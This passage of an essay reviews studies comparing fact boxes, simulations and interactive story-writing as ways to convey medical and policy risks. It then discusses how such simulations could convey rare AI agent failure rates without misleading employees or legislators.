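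The fact box was at least as good at teaching the numbers. In *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022), 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists estimated six benefits and harms. The only clear difference between the formats was that more pain specialists got the risk of falls and fractures right with the fact box (30%) than with the simulation (15%). In *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* (Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues, 2021), pharmacists' estimates were also more accurate after the fact box. Neither format worked especially well, though. Strong opioids considerably reduce pain in about 41 out of 100 patients, but the pharmacists' average estimate fell only from 84 to 67 with the fact box and to 73 with the simulation.

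The simulation seemed to affect behavior more. Nine months later, general practitioners who had seen it reported prescribing strong opioids to about 2 fewer patients in every 100 than those who had seen the fact box, after adjustment for their earlier prescribing habits. The difference was about the same among pain specialists. Patients followed the same pattern in *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks* (Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022). Those who saw the fact box estimated the risks more accurately, but those who saw the simulation were more likely to say later that they had cut down on opioids or stopped taking them.

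This resembles the gap between estimates and choices in the gambling experiments, though the evidence is weaker. The doctors reported all their behavior themselves, and almost 30% did not answer the follow-up survey. Fewer than 5% of the doctors had run the simulation more than once or used its filters. A change in prescriptions nine months after one viewing of a short animation would be surprising, so the result needs repeating with pharmacy records.

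### Vaccine-hesitant Germans

The largest of these medical studies, *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023), compared a simulation with text. Its 1,255 participants, recruited in spring 2022, were German residents who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine and were undecided about getting one. The simulation and text groups received the same information on how many of 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people would fall ill, need hospital treatment or die, and on the vaccine's side effects.

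| Change after the information | Simulation | Text |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to get vaccinated | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Less willing to get vaccinated | 9.7% | 10.8% |
| More favorable view of benefits compared with harms | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| Less favorable view of benefits compared with harms | 7.3% | 11.0% |

The simulation changed judgments of the vaccine much more than it changed willingness to get vaccinated. By chance, the people who got the simulation started with a worse opinion of the vaccine, so their opinions had more room to improve. The researchers adjusted for this and still found an advantage for the simulation. But they did not test a fact box, which might have done as well.

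### The As-If Machine

These tools show people what happens to others, but the software in *The As-If Machine*, the study that compared writing about a policy risk with reading about it, puts the user in the scenario. She answers questions about her life, and the system uses her answers to write the opening of a story in which a policy risk has become real for her. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes. When she pauses, an AI suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

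The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. One group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Another read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A placebo group used the same software to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colors. The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its readers got a scenario from a NATO workshop.

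The table shows how many standard deviations higher the writers scored than each of the other groups. "Closeness" means how concrete and personally relevant the risk felt.

| Outcome | Compared with readers | Compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Closeness, satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
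| Support for satellite cybersecurity | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Interaction made both risks feel closer than description did. It was also clearly better at changing opinions on satellites. For example, writers rated the personal importance of satellite cybersecurity at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 among readers and 69 in the placebo group. On science funding, the writers' advantage over readers only just reached statistical significance. The researchers suggest that opinions about science funding were more settled, since the news had covered it about 30 times as much. Consistent with this, writing made no difference to support for science funding among people who already knew the subject fairly well.

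However, the descriptions were a weak comparison, because readers' opinions differed little from the placebo group's in both experiments. On science funding, the stories also differed in content. The writers imagined their own care getting worse, while the readers learned about a stranger's recovery. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from interaction. Participants answered immediately after the task, so the effects may not have lasted.

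Some participants found the stories hard to believe. Of the 78 substantive complaints about the satellite task, 29 were about plausibility, including one that the story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable." One suggestion mentioned a call to a participant's aunt, who had died. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. The stories also gave participants no reason to revise their estimates of how likely a satellite attack is, because every story started with one.

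### A faithful rate or a visible failure

A simulation that draws outcomes at their true rate hardly ever shows a very rare event. Suppose a company uses an agent that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. Before employees decide whether to check its work, the company has each of them press a button 100 times, with each press simulating one task.

About 99 employees out of 100 will see no mistake. The other one will usually see one mistake in 100 tasks, which is 100 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Nobody sees the true rate, and almost everybody has had another run of safe experience, which could make them check less. An employee would have to press the button once a second for nearly two hours to have an even chance of seeing a mistake.

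The company could make the mistake more visible in several ways:

| What the employee sees | Chance of seeing a mistake | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single tasks | 1% | She concludes that the agent is safe |
| A year of work (1,250 tasks) by each of 20 colleagues | 92% | She takes a rate per year for a rate per task |
| Ten years of her own work | 71% | She assumes that the agent will stay the same for ten years |
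| A grid of 10,000 dots, one of them red | 100% | She learns the rate but not what a mistake is like |
| A staged mistake, with the true rate beside it | 100% | She remembers the mistake and forgets the rate |

Pooling many people's experience seems the best of these ways to convey the rate. If the company simulates a year's work by 100 employees, about 12 will encounter at least one serious mistake. That is frequent enough to notice, easy to remember, and accurate. Extending the time span works for stable risks such as floods, but agents change too quickly for a ten-year simulation to be very informative.

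Pairing a simulation with numbers could correct the impression that a vivid mistake leaves. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley's risk tool is encouraging evidence for this, although investment gains and losses are much more common than one-in-10,000 events. Judging by the button experiments, the company should state the rate before the first press. How best to combine simulation and numbers is still uncertain. *Providing information for decision making* compares description, simulation and mixtures of both, and ends by listing gaps in what researchers know about communicating probabilities.

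A misleading rate matters less if the aim is to practice a response. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators far more often than engines fail, and they don't conclude that flying is dangerous. An employee could practice stopping an agent that has started to delete files. In the satellite experiment, 23% of the comments on what worked described rehearsing a response. But a company that runs such drills should give employees the true rate separately, and shouldn't treat their fear afterwards as evidence of how much risk they face.

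### When nobody knows the rate

For many AI risks, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. A writer can acknowledge this in a report, but a simulation can't run without a probability, so its designer has to guess one. Users may then treat that guess as something they have observed for themselves.

One remedy is to run the simulation separately for each serious estimate. Suppose one expert thinks the agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks and another thinks once in 100,000. In a simulated year, about 71 employees out of 100 would experience a mistake if the first expert is right, and about 1 in 100 if the second is. Seeing both results shows the user how much the risk depends on which expert is right. If the designer averaged the two estimates, the user would see a rate of about one in 2,000, which neither expert believes.

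Even a simulator with the right average failure rate can mislead people. If it draws each task independently, mistakes will be spread across employees and months. Real failures may come all at once, as when a faulty update affects every copy of an agent on the same day. A simulator also can't produce kinds of failure its designer didn't think of. It is therefore better suited to known failures with measured rates, such as misdirected emails, than to unprecedented ones, such as the first AI attack on a water supply.

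### Informing or persuading

Researchers often judge these tools by whether people do what the researchers think they should. Of the 25 studies covered in *Interactive, Narrative-Based Digital Health Interventions for Vaccine Communication*, 12 measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, and most of those 12 reported an increase. Steering people toward a choice is a reasonable goal for a health authority with good evidence that a vaccine works, but it is harder to defend when experts disagree about the risk, as they do about many AI risks.

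The same software could serve either side of such a dispute. An AI company could let legislators sample hundreds of uneventful days, and a campaign group could have them write about the day an AI system cut off their city's power. In both cases, the legislators would feel they had discovered something for themselves. The As-If Machine's developers acknowledge that it could make invented risks feel personally relevant. They told participants the general scenario in advance, but someone else using the software could leave that out.

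Correcting errors in both directions is one sign that a tool informs people. Patients in the opioid trial had overestimated the drugs' benefits and underestimated their harms, and both formats reduced both errors. In the vaccine study, about a tenth of the people who used the simulation became less willing to get vaccinated, as one would expect from a tool that shows harms as well as benefits.

Researchers could also test a simulation of AI risk directly by varying only the failure rate. They would randomly assign some participants to a version in which an agent fails once in 100 tasks and the rest to one in which it fails once in a million. If both groups came away equally worried, the simulation would be conveying what a failure is like but not how likely it is.
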